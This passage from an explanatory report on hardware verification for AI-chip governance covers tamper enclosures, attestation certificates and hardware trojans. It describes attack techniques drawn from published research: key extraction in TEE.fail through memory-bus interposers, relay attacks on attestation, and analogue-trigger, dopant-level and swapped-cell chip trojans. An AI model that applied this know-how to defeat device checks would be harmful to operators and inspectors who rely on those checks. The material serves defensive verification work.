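The reflectors also help against a cleverer attacker, who builds a copy of the computer to learn how a needle changes the signal, then transmits the opposite change to hide it. If the device keeps switching the reflectors at random, the attacker doesn't know which change to cancel. With random switching, fewer than 10 per cent of the needles escaped detection at the best frequencies. The team calculated the effect of the cancelling signal from their measurements rather than transmitting one, but they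 assumed the attacker had a perfect link to the receiver, which a real attacker would struggle to achieve.

### Fitting an enclosure around AI chips

Heat is the main obstacle to enclosing an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. A network tap produces far less heat than an AI chip, so a conventional HSM enclosure would suit it much better.

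Petrie and Aarne consider putting the boundary either between the chip and its cooling plate or around both. The first has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The second has to let coolant through, and every opening is a possible way in. For air cooling, they suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio to check that the foam has not changed shape. The fan experiments suggest that moving parts would make this check much less sensitive unless the designers could cancel their effect.

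Liquid cooling allows a neater arrangement, in which liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and a heat exchanger in the wall passes its heat to a second loop outside. For a rack of 72 B200 chips, the exchanger would have to transfer at least 86 kilowatts.

The boundary can enclose a single chip, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne's analysis implies these trade-offs:

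| Boundary | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The manufacturer can add it early, and tampering would probably require a focused ion beam | Heat has to cross it, and the chip should encrypt all data that leaves it |
| Tray | It can follow standard tray dimensions and protects the links between the chips inside | One fault may force the operator to open or discard several chips |
| Rack | It is likely to be the quickest to design and install | It has the largest surface to defend and the most parts that can fail |

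Large enclosures are awkward because they have to be opened for repairs. Suppose that each chip has a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a year. A rack of 72 would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of needing no repairs that year. Operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

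An enclosure with a battery must also stay powered in transit from the factory to the data centre, which is when the NSA opened routers. O'Gara and colleagues compare keeping it powered to keeping goods refrigerated, which shippers already do. An enclosure PUF doesn't need power in transit, because the device checks the cover when it next starts. If someone has drilled through the cover on the way, the device fails to produce its key.

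### False alarms and missed attacks

A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. After a false alarm, the operator can inspect the device and enrol it again if the response only erased keys, but cannot recover a chip that the response destroyed.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 individually enclosed chips has one false alarm every thousand years on average, for example, the data centre loses 100 chips a year, or about two a week. Enclosing the chips in racks of 72 instead would not change the average loss if each rack's enclosure had the same false-alarm rate as a single chip's, but the operator would lose 72 chips at a time.

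Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. A sensor that takes one reading a second could average at most one false alarm in about 32 billion readings. Staat and colleagues' server test lasted ten days, and they chose the threshold to fit the readings. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of one every three or four days.

Whether to destroy a chip after an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. With 100 false alarms and one real attack a year, about 1 per cent of alarms are real. Automatic destruction is then worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than about 100 chips. That is unlikely if the attacker gains only the use of one AI chip, but plausible if the chip holds keys that expose many other chips. A compromise is to erase the keys at any alarm and destroy the chip only when several different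 sensors are triggered, although this gives the attacker more time to disable the destruction mechanism.

Automatic destruction also gives saboteurs a new way to attack a data centre, because they could jam the sensors to make a rival's chips destroy themselves. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming their radio system gains an attacker nothing, since it only triggers the response, but this is true of an attacker who wants the keys, not of a saboteur. A state that agrees to put such enclosures in its data centres would have good reason to worry about this kind of sabotage.

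### Can a state get in?

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break. Nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, though researchers did break an older IBM model. The lack of public attacks is only weak evidence of security, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few academics study the devices.

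The cost per device matters more than whether a break-in is possible. If defeating each enclosure cost $100,000, freeing 10,000 AI chips would cost $1 billion, and a state might do better to buy or make other chips. As with seals, cost deters a state far less when it needs to defeat only one critical device, such as a network tap. A state may also ruin several units while developing the attack, so an operator should control who can buy spare enclosures to practise on.

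The operator can make an attack riskier by watching for devices that stop reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send a signed message that all is well, and that someone investigate whenever one doesn't arrive. An attacker would then have to get in without interrupting the messages, or explain the gap to an inspector.

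## Can a device prove its identity with a manufacturer's certificate?

An enclosure can protect a device's secret key, but the operator still needs to know which device the key belongs to. Checking a PUF's responses requires a secret table, whereas anyone can check the signature on a manufacturer's certificate without holding a secret.

### From a factory key to a signed reply

Certificates rely on digital signatures. A device signs a message with a private key that it never reveals. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce one. An operator could check a network tap as follows.

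1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a private key in the tap's main chip, usually by blowing microscopic fuses. Some chips derive the key from a PUF instead.
2. The maker signs a certificate that contains the tap's public key, model and serial number. The factory's own signing key has a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a root key that the maker guards closely.
3. When the tap starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. Engineers call the hashes "measurements" and the process "measured boot".
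4. The operator sends the tap a fresh random number.
5. The tap signs the number together with its measurements and returns the result with its certificates.
6. The operator checks every signature up to the root, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked any certificate, and compares the measurements with the values the maker has published for approved software.

The fresh number prevents replay, as an unused PUF challenge does. The measurements show only which software the tap started with, so an attacker who exploits a bug later can change the tap's behaviour without changing the measurements.

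Measured boot only records what ran and, unlike secure boot, doesn't block anything. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, describe a standard called DICE that goes further and makes the device's keys depend on its software. The chip combines its permanent secret with a hash of the first software that anyone can change:

device identifier = Hash(secret ‖ Hash(first software))

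The sign ‖ means the chip joins the two values end to end. The chip then derives its keys from the identifier. If an attacker changes one character of that software, the inner hash changes, and so do the identifier and the keys. The altered tap can no longer sign with the key in its old certificate. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so the device needs a way to certify the new ones.

### How Nvidia's AI chips do it

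Nvidia's data-centre chips already work much like this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on the H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip. At start-up, permanent code in the chip authenticates the first firmware, measures the security fuses and derives a second key. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key, which signs the reports.

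The full chain has five certificates, two from the chip and three from the driver on the host computer. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate, so the checking software replaces the root with its own copy. The software checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate is no longer valid, then requests a report with 64 measurement records. Another Nvidia service supplies the reference values, and the chip fails if any measurement doesn't match. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results also record whether secure boot is on and whether the chip's debugging facilities are enabled.

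The evidence supports the claim that Nvidia's attestation shows a genuine chip started with approved firmware and settings. Nvidia describes attestation more broadly, as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Nvidia's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections to its memory, where the data is unencrypted. Outsiders also can't fully audit the design. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, a talk and the one open-source component, and the patents and the talk differ on which part of the chip produces the attestation report.

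A second company's check of an Nvidia chip may still depend on Nvidia. Intel offers a service that verifies an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip together, but it forwards the Nvidia evidence to Nvidia's service and includes Nvidia's assessment in its own result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error.

A genuine chip can also fail verification. Nvidia repairs some chips of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Older drivers don't recognise the change and report a mismatch. An operator who sees many harmless failures may start to ignore them, so each repair needs a signed record that explains the new measurements.

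### Counterfeits and signed parts lists

Buyers of computer equipment rarely check any of this. Most organisations consider only a device's visible state, according to Boyens, Diamond and colleagues (2022) in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Onur Aksoy built a large business on that habit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) reports that a US court sentenced him in May 2024 to six and a half years in prison for trafficking in fraudulent and counterfeit Cisco network equipment, and that he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million. The devices came from China and Hong Kong with false Cisco labels, stickers and boxes. *CEO Gets 6 Years for Selling Counterfeit Equipment* (2024) reports that most were older, cheaper Cisco models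 modified to pass as better ones. Some reached support systems for US fighter jets, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency.

A serial number wouldn't have exposed such a device, because a counterfeiter can copy a valid one from a genuine unit. A certificate might have, but only if it named the model, because an old Cisco switch in a new Cisco box could still prove that Cisco made it. The operator therefore has to check that the certificate is valid and that its model and serial number match the order.

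A certificate for one chip, like a PUF, doesn't verify the rest of the machine. In the NIST project, the manufacturer lists the computer's components in a signed record and binds the record to a key in the machine's security chip. On delivery, the buyer verifies the signature and uses software to compare the list with the components in the machine. The buyer can repeat the comparison while the computer is in use, and the project's monitoring system raises an alert if a component or the firmware changes unexpectedly.

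The demonstration covered Seagate hard drives, as well as laptops and servers from several makers, including Dell, HP and Intel. It did not cover AI chips or network taps. NIST calls it a prototype that used some tools not yet made into products, and warns adopters to expect gaps.

The method is good at catching ordinary changes, such as a cheaper drive or a missing memory module. It is much weaker against a careful attacker, because software generally identifies a component from what the component reports. A malicious network card that reports the expected model and serial number would match the list unless it also had to sign a reply with its own key. An extra chip that reports nothing would not appear in the comparison. A compromised part fitted by the maker would also match, because the signed list would describe it accurately. The next section discusses this problem.

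### A genuine device can answer for a false one

Certificates are vulnerable to the same relay attack as PUFs. A counterfeit tap can forward the operator's random number to a genuine tap elsewhere and return a valid, fresh signature. Bryan Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). In Parno's version, malicious software on a user's computer forwards the questions to the security chip of a computer that the attacker controls.

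Better cryptography can't solve this by itself. Even if the operator encrypts the conversation so that only the holder of the certified key can read it, the counterfeit can still forward the messages without reading them. The certificate links a key to a device that the maker once produced, but the operator has only assumed that this is the device on the bench.

The attack is easiest when the operator accepts any genuine device of the right model, because the attacker can then buy one. If the operator knows the public key of the specific tap they ordered, the attacker has to obtain that tap and keep it running. This is harder, but an attacker who intercepts the delivery would already have the tap.

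### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on real servers that combined a stolen key with a reply borrowed from another device. It targets trusted execution environments (TEEs), which encrypt a program's memory and isolate it from other software. A TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own computers are processing (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Nvidia's version depends on a TEE in the server's Intel or AMD processor.

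The *TEE.fail* attack by Chuang, Seto and colleagues required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The team built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker monitor the traffic. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000. The board could monitor only one memory channel, so the team altered the operating system to put the data they wanted there. They also controlled when the protected program ran, to synchronize it with their recording equipment.

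The traffic was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic: the same data at the same address always produced the same scrambled result. That was enough to extract a signing key. For every signature, the processor chooses a secret random number *k*. In the usual elliptic-curve scheme, one part of the signature is

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is the other part of the signature and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to find the private key:

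*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

The signing program processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table. The team recorded the scrambled form of every table entry, then recovered *k* from a single signature by matching the lookups against their records. If the program took four bits at a time, for instance, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit *k*.

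The key came from a fully updated Intel server, and the team could use it to sign a false report for any machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also extracted signing keys from a protected program on an AMD server.

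The researchers took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Their server then passed Nvidia's check while running its work with no TEE protection. Normally, trusted software on the main processor makes sure that the Nvidia chip it has checked is the one that does the work. Because the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could bypass this safeguard.

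*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025) says that AMD plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the encryption on existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers did vary the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

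The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider to guard the building, but it doesn't help a verifier, because the prover owns the building and is the suspected attacker. The attack is also cheap enough for a commercial actor, the lowest of Ansari's three tiers. A network tap could avoid this weakness by keeping its keys and signing calculations inside one chip and out of external memory.

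### Connecting the key to the device on the bench

The most dependable way to rule out a relay, as with a PUF, is to connect directly to the tap in a room or box that blocks radio signals, with nothing else connected to it. If the tap still signs a fresh number, the key is inside it. An inspector who opens the case and knows what the memory slots should look like can also find an interposer, which someone has to install by hand. But the inspection can't be repeated every hour, and a prover could add an interposer after the inspector leaves unless a seal or camera covers the slots.

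Timing the replies can work between visits. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a tap's signing time varies by one millisecond, an attacker can hide an equally fast device up to 100 km away. A relay to a room 20 metres away adds only about 0.2 microseconds, plus any delay from the forwarding equipment. Timing can therefore rule out a relay to another country, but hardly one to another rack. If the attacker has extracted the key, as in TEE.fail, timing doesn't help, because the false device can sign the replies itself.

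The operator can also keep a list of approved devices. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain services have begun to do this. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. This arrangement suits a company whose customers trust it, but in an inspected data centre the verifier would have to compile the list and be present when each device was installed in its rack.

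A designer can tie the key to an enclosure by deriving the key from the cover, as Immler and colleagues did. This stops an attacker from moving the chip to another box or fitting an interposer inside undetected. The attacker can still relay challenges to the genuine tap, which can answer from inside its intact enclosure somewhere else. The operator would also need a mark on the outside to match the box to the key, such as a reflective-particle tag photographed when the key was enrolled.

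*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify, to provide evidence about the room as well as the chips. Much of the technology exists, but Aarne points out that nobody has standardised it, which makes it hard to write into a regulation or treaty.

### Keys that cannot be replaced

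All these checks assume that nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. That assumption became less certain in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the attack on next-generation cryptography that Anthropic had published that week.

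The agencies have not said which algorithms are affected, how practical an attack would be, or whether it would need a quantum computer. US officials see no "immediate and widespread threat", and Whitehouse expects exploitation to remain limited to national security agencies rather than criminals. *Digital security* (Gongora) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after a briefing from AI companies to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice is not an official finding, but most device certificates use one of those two systems.

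If such an attack became practical, the attacker could calculate a tap's private key from its certificate without touching the tap. Seals and enclosures would not help, and neither would a PUF that generates the same kind of key, because a PUF protects the key's storage, not the mathematics that links the key to the certificate. An attacker who calculated the maker's root key could issue certificates for devices that never existed. Attackers with only ordinary criminals' tools may be no threat here, but safety devices have to withstand states, which are the attackers Whitehouse has in mind.

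A website can change its keys with a software update, but a key stored in fuses is permanent. So is the start-up code that checks signatures, if the maker built it into the silicon. The NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to newer algorithms by the end of 2030 and everything else by 2035. A tap installed in 2027 and used for ten years would still be in service after both deadlines.

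ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Whitehouse advising organisations to design systems whose cryptography they can easily change. An IBM cryptographer in the same article suggests combining methods that rest on different mathematics. A tap could hold keys for two such methods and sign each reply with both. The operator would accept a reply only if both signatures were valid, so an attacker would have to break both.

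Sisinni and colleagues' design can replace a device's identity remotely while keeping the same PUF. The replacement has to happen while the old key is still secure. Once that key is no longer secure, an attacker who can forge the old signature could request a new certificate in the tap's name, and the operator would have to visit the tap to tell the attacker's request from the tap's own.

### Certificates compared with PUFs

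| | Certificate for a stored key | PUF checked against a secret table | Certificate for a PUF-derived key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The maker, and every factory that can issue certificates | Whoever enrolled the device and keeps the table | The maker and its factories, including for the PUF's design |
| What an attacker can steal | The device's key, or a factory's signing key | The table, or enough responses to predict the rest | The device's key while the chip is using it, or a factory's signing key |
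| What can be revoked | The certificate of a device or a whole factory | The device's entry in the table | The certificate, and some designs can then generate a new key |
| If public-key cryptography fails | An attacker can impersonate the device | The check still works | An attacker can impersonate the device |

Revocation only works if somebody knows about the theft. In TEE.fail, the server's status stayed "up to date" because Intel couldn't tell that the server's key had leaked. Revoking a factory's certificate can also affect legitimate devices. Nvidia has separate signing authorities at the sites that manufacture its network switches, which limits the damage if one authority's key leaks, but revoking an authority would also invalidate the certificates of all the genuine switches it had signed.

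An operator can reduce this dependence by recording each tap's public key at enrolment and accepting only the recorded keys. A counterfeit with a valid certificate signed with a stolen factory key would then fail. The list of keys isn't secret, so the prover and verifier can each keep a copy. The verifier can also remove a suspect tap from the list without waiting for the manufacturer, whose government may be the one being inspected.

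## Can a buyer tell whether a chip was malicious when it was made?

A network tap whose main chip contains a hardware trojan can pass every identity check, because the operator enrolled that same chip and the maker certified its key. Its software measurements also match, since they don't cover the chip's circuits. The operator has to look for the trojan directly, usually without seeing the chip's design.

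A trojan could come from the designer or from the factory. Most chip companies design chips but do not make them, and NIST notes that they depend on offshore factories, known as foundries, especially for the most advanced processes. Comparing the chip with its design may expose a trojan that a foundry added, but not one that was already in the design.

### When the supplier is the attacker

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, an armed group and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day, and the two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Intelligence officers told The New York Times that the firm was an Israeli front, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving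 the operation.

Reuters reported that each pager's battery had a thin sheet of plastic explosive between its two cells, and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything wrong. A factory seal or a signed parts list would not have helped, because the attacker would have supplied both. Dismantling one battery and analysing its contents would probably have revealed the explosive if the whole batch carried it, as the scale of the blasts suggests.

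A trojan is hard to find by dismantling a chip, because it may consist of a few transistors among billions and may look exactly like the circuit it replaced.

### How trojans hide

Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. The simplest trojans are made of extra logic gates, like those that hid some traffic in the first section's tap. Triggers built this way are fairly large. According to *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots, comparing a 64-bit number with a fixed value takes more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors.

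Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, shrank the trigger to a single gate by using an analogue circuit. The gate contains a small capacitor and a larger one, and it taps a wire that ordinary software rarely uses. Each time the wire switches on, the small capacitor shares its charge with the larger one and raises its voltage by

Δ*V* = *C*<sub>small</sub>(*V*<sub>supply</sub> − *V*<sub>0</sub>) / (*C*<sub>small</sub> + *C*<sub>large</sub>)

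where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the larger capacitor's voltage beforehand. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the larger capacitor is nine times the size of the small one. The first step adds 0.1 volts, the second 0.09, and the total passes half a volt on the seventh. The charge also leaks away continually, so occasional switching never fills the capacitor. An attacker's program can make the wire switch rapidly, and the full capacitor then flips the bit that gives a program complete control of the processor.

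Yang and colleagues added this gate to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked, and five ordinary test programs never triggered it at any of six temperatures between −25 and 100 °C.

A trojan doesn't have to add anything to the layout. Manufacturers make transistors by adding impurities called dopants to the silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the type of dopant in selected transistors so that a circuit always gave the same output. The wiring and the visible outlines of the transistors did not change.

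The researchers applied the method to the design of the random number generator in an Intel processor family. The generator should produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers, but in the altered version only 32 bits were unpredictable. Its output still passed a standard set of randomness tests, and the circuit passed its built-in self-test. A tap that used such a generator to make its signing key would enrol normally. An attacker who knew about the change could find the key by trying about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

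In their second example, Becker and colleagues changed only how much power two gates used. For two of the eight possible inputs, an altered gate used about 120 femtojoules of energy instead of about 68. The chip's outputs were all correct, but an attacker who measured its power consumption could recover its secret key.

The most recent method exploits standard cells, the ready-made layouts for simple functions that designers assemble into chips. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found cells that do opposite things but look the same under an electron microscope, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which swaps 1s and 0s.

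They made a small processor run every program with full privileges by swapping two such cells in one version of it and three in another. The swaps required no changes to the wiring. The team did not manufacture either version. These trojans have no trigger, so a test program that attempted a forbidden operation would expose them. Hiding them behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

### Can tests set off the trojan?

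A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs. Manufacturers do this routinely to find defects, but a trojan, unlike a defect, can be designed to stay inactive until it receives a secret signal. If that signal is one 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Testers can improve their chances by focusing on rare events inside the chip, because attackers tend to build triggers from them. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) do this in *COVERT* for bought processors whose design is secret. They study an open-source processor that runs the same instructions, list 368 events that could occur in it, and have a language model write programs to cause them. If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. On two other processors, the programs activated more than 80 per cent of the triggers based on the rarest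 5 per cent of events.

Both of those processors were open-source designs standing in for commercial ones, so the team could look inside to see whether a trigger had fired. The buyer of a closed chip can see only its outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that most software runs the same way with or without special privileges, so a test could set off their trojan without anyone noticing. The method also depends on finding an open processor with similar instructions, which may not exist for the specialised circuits that hash a tap's traffic.

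### Comparing power and timing

A trojan draws some power and may slow the signals around it, so a tester can run the same inputs on a suspect chip and a trusted reference chip, then compare their power use, temperature or delays.

The power used by a small trojan is lost in measurement noise. According to Yang and colleagues, an early version of this method could detect only trojans that made up at least 0.01 per cent of the circuit, and their own trojan was about a tenth of that size. They estimated that its trigger used at most half a microwatt, while their measurements of the whole processor, which used between 6 and 24 milliwatts, varied by up to 3 microwatts either way.

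The tester must also find a trustworthy reference chip. Comparing chips with one another reveals one that differs from the rest, but Flashbots points out that it misses a trojan they all contain. An operator could make a reference by recording the power use and timing of a few chips, then dismantling them to look for trojans. If they are clean, the recordings can serve as the standard for the chips still in use, though they are only as reliable as the examination.

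### Imaging a chip against its design

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the fullest public test of such examinations, a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues. The team had the design files for four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features.

CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how researchers removed material from each chip until they could photograph its lowest layers with an electron microscope, which took 4,225 images for the 65 nanometre chip alone. Software then laid the images over the design file and compared them cell by cell.

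The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so one member altered the design files instead. This created the same kind of mismatch between design and chip that a dishonest foundry would cause. The others searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28 nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in every 3,000. A person can check that many suspect cells by eye, so the false alarms add work but do not rule out the method.

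The overall figure overstates how well detection worked on the newest chip. Of the 40 changes, 24 swapped one standard cell for another, six on each chip. The table shows the results for these swaps, alongside the results of a newer method that Dorschel and colleagues tried on the same images.

| Process | Swaps | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
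|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The original search therefore missed half the swaps on the 28 nanometre chip. Puschner's team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and better software would make such swaps detectable.

Dorschel and colleagues' method compares only the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It first combines up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then scores two types by the share of their vias that line up. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1. On the 65 nanometre chip, the software mistook bright blemishes for vias, which caused the thousands of false alarms. The older method worked better on those images, and the team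 suggests using both.

The new method found all 24 swaps, but a well-informed attacker could still evade it. The 2023 swaps were largely arbitrary, whereas an attacker would choose cells that look alike. The 28 nanometre library had five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns (a score of 1), and the 90 and 40 nanometre libraries had one such pair each. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within these pairs, their method missed a large share of them. A sharper microscope would help little, because the via patterns have no differences to detect.

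Designers can remove this weakness by not using the ambiguous cells. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues barred nine cell types from their 28 nanometre processor, which made it 0.013 per cent larger and changed its speed and power by less than 0.05 per cent. A company commissioning a chip for a safety device has little reason not to do the same. Someone who buys a finished chip can only ask whether the designer excluded these cells.

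Two other kinds of change could escape detection. Puschner's team imaged only the lowest layers, so their method would miss a change confined to the wiring above. Ordinary imaging also misses altered doping. Other researchers have since made doping visible, but Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching the layers needed to see it costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

Leading AI chips use processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike as features shrink, though they base this on a single 28 nanometre library. A network tap does not need the fastest transistors, so its designer could choose an older process whose chips inspectors can examine.

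### Checking the design itself

Imaging can only show that a chip matches its design, so somebody also has to check the design. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes software that searches a design file for trojans without needing a clean version for comparison. The software rewrites the design as a network of simple gates, learns which patterns of connection are common, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. An engineer then examines the most unusual gates first.

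The software handled designs with up to 9.87 million nodes, which Popryho and colleagues believe is a first for trojan detection. Even the largest test was small compared with modern chips, which they say often have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. Their method does not cover analogue triggers, altered doping or changes to the physical layout, and it can't detect anything a foundry adds later. It also assumes that a trojan's connections look unusual. An attacker who had the software could keep revising a trojan until it ranked low.

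Buyers rarely have a design file to check a chip against. Designers can publish the code that describes a chip's behaviour and the list of gates derived from it, except for any parts they license from other companies. The final layout also contains the foundry's own cells, which are usually confidential. Flashbots lists several security chips, including OpenTitan, whose designs are only partly public for this reason. Outsiders can look for flaws in the published parts, but they can't compare a finished chip with its complete layout.

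The most advanced process Flashbots found with openly published cells was 130 nanometres. Making a chip at that size can cost 20 times as much as making the same chip at 28 nanometres, and the chip can be five to ten times worse in speed or power use. That might be acceptable for a small chip that only stores a tap's key and signs its reports, but it would be a serious handicap for one that has to hash all the traffic leaving a data centre.

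Flashbots suggests a compromise in which the foundry shows its confidential files to a few examiners. They would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the published list of gates and that images of a real chip match the layout. One honest examiner could expose a false claim, but the foundry would choose the examiners. The foundry might also object to anyone publishing images of its chips. Flashbots warns that design teams could lose access to advanced processes if they took part.

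A buyer can use infrared light to examine a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to certain infrared wavelengths, so a camera can show roughly where the transistors are through the back of the chip. It can't show the wiring or the individual cells. It might reveal a trigger made of 400 transistors in a place that should be empty, but it would miss a single analogue gate or a swapped cell. The back of the chip also has to be bare, so an operator who wants to wrap the chip in a tamper-sensing mesh has to photograph it first and watch it until the mesh is in place.

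Designers can also try to leave a foundry no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7 nanometre process, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the experts could exploit.

### When one dismantled chip is evidence about another

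Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so a chip in a working tap has never been inspected this way. The inspector has to infer what the installed chip is like from a dismantled one, and whether that inference is sound depends on how the foundry made the two chips.

A foundry uses a set of masks to print the same pattern on every wafer, a disc of silicon that it cuts into many chips. If the masks contain an extra gate or a swapped cell, every chip made with them will have it. But a foundry that wanted to attack one customer could make a second set of masks and use it only for that customer's order. Dismantling a chip made with the first set would then not show whether the customer's chips had been altered.

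An inspector can apply a finding from one chip to another only if both came from the same masks and the same batch of wafers, because some properties depend on settings that the foundry can change between batches. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a trojan that alters the manufacturing process so that chips wear out early. It doesn't change the printed pattern, so a clean chip from one batch would not rule it out in a chip from another, even if both were made with the same masks.

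The evidence that chips share an origin usually comes from the foundry, which may itself have tampered with them. If the maker chooses the samples for inspection, it can choose clean ones. The operator should therefore take delivery of the whole batch, pick chips at random to dismantle, and only then assign the rest to devices. The number to dismantle is calculated in a later section. Comparing the power use and infrared images of all the chips beforehand could also reveal a mixture of two versions, if the difference is large enough to measure.

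Even if the masks and batch match perfectly, an individual chip could still have been altered. Someone with a focused ion beam can rewire one chip after manufacture, and factories load keys and settings into chips individually.

### Why no single check is enough

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, considers these problems together. In it, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), publishing through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out how an attacker could compromise a chip at each stage from design to manufacture, and identify the attacks that would do most damage. They then evaluate the existing countermeasures and conclude that none gives sufficient protection by itself. The results in this section support them, since each method has a different blind spot:

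| Trojan | Functional tests | Power and timing comparison | Imaging against the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logic with a rare trigger | Probably miss it | Finds it only if it is large enough | Should find it |
| Single-gate analogue trigger | Almost certainly miss it | Too small to measure | May find a gate that is not in the design |
| Altered doping | Find it only if it changes outputs that the test checks | May find it if it changes power use | Misses it without special imaging |
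| Swapped lookalike cells | Find it if it has no trigger and the test uses the affected function | Untested | Misses it unless the designer barred those cells |
| Trojan in the original design | Probably miss it | Misses it if the reference chip also has it | Misses it |

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, reserving the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would matter most. Safety devices would be strong candidates for those checks, since a data centre has few enough of them to justify inspections that would be too expensive for ordinary hardware.

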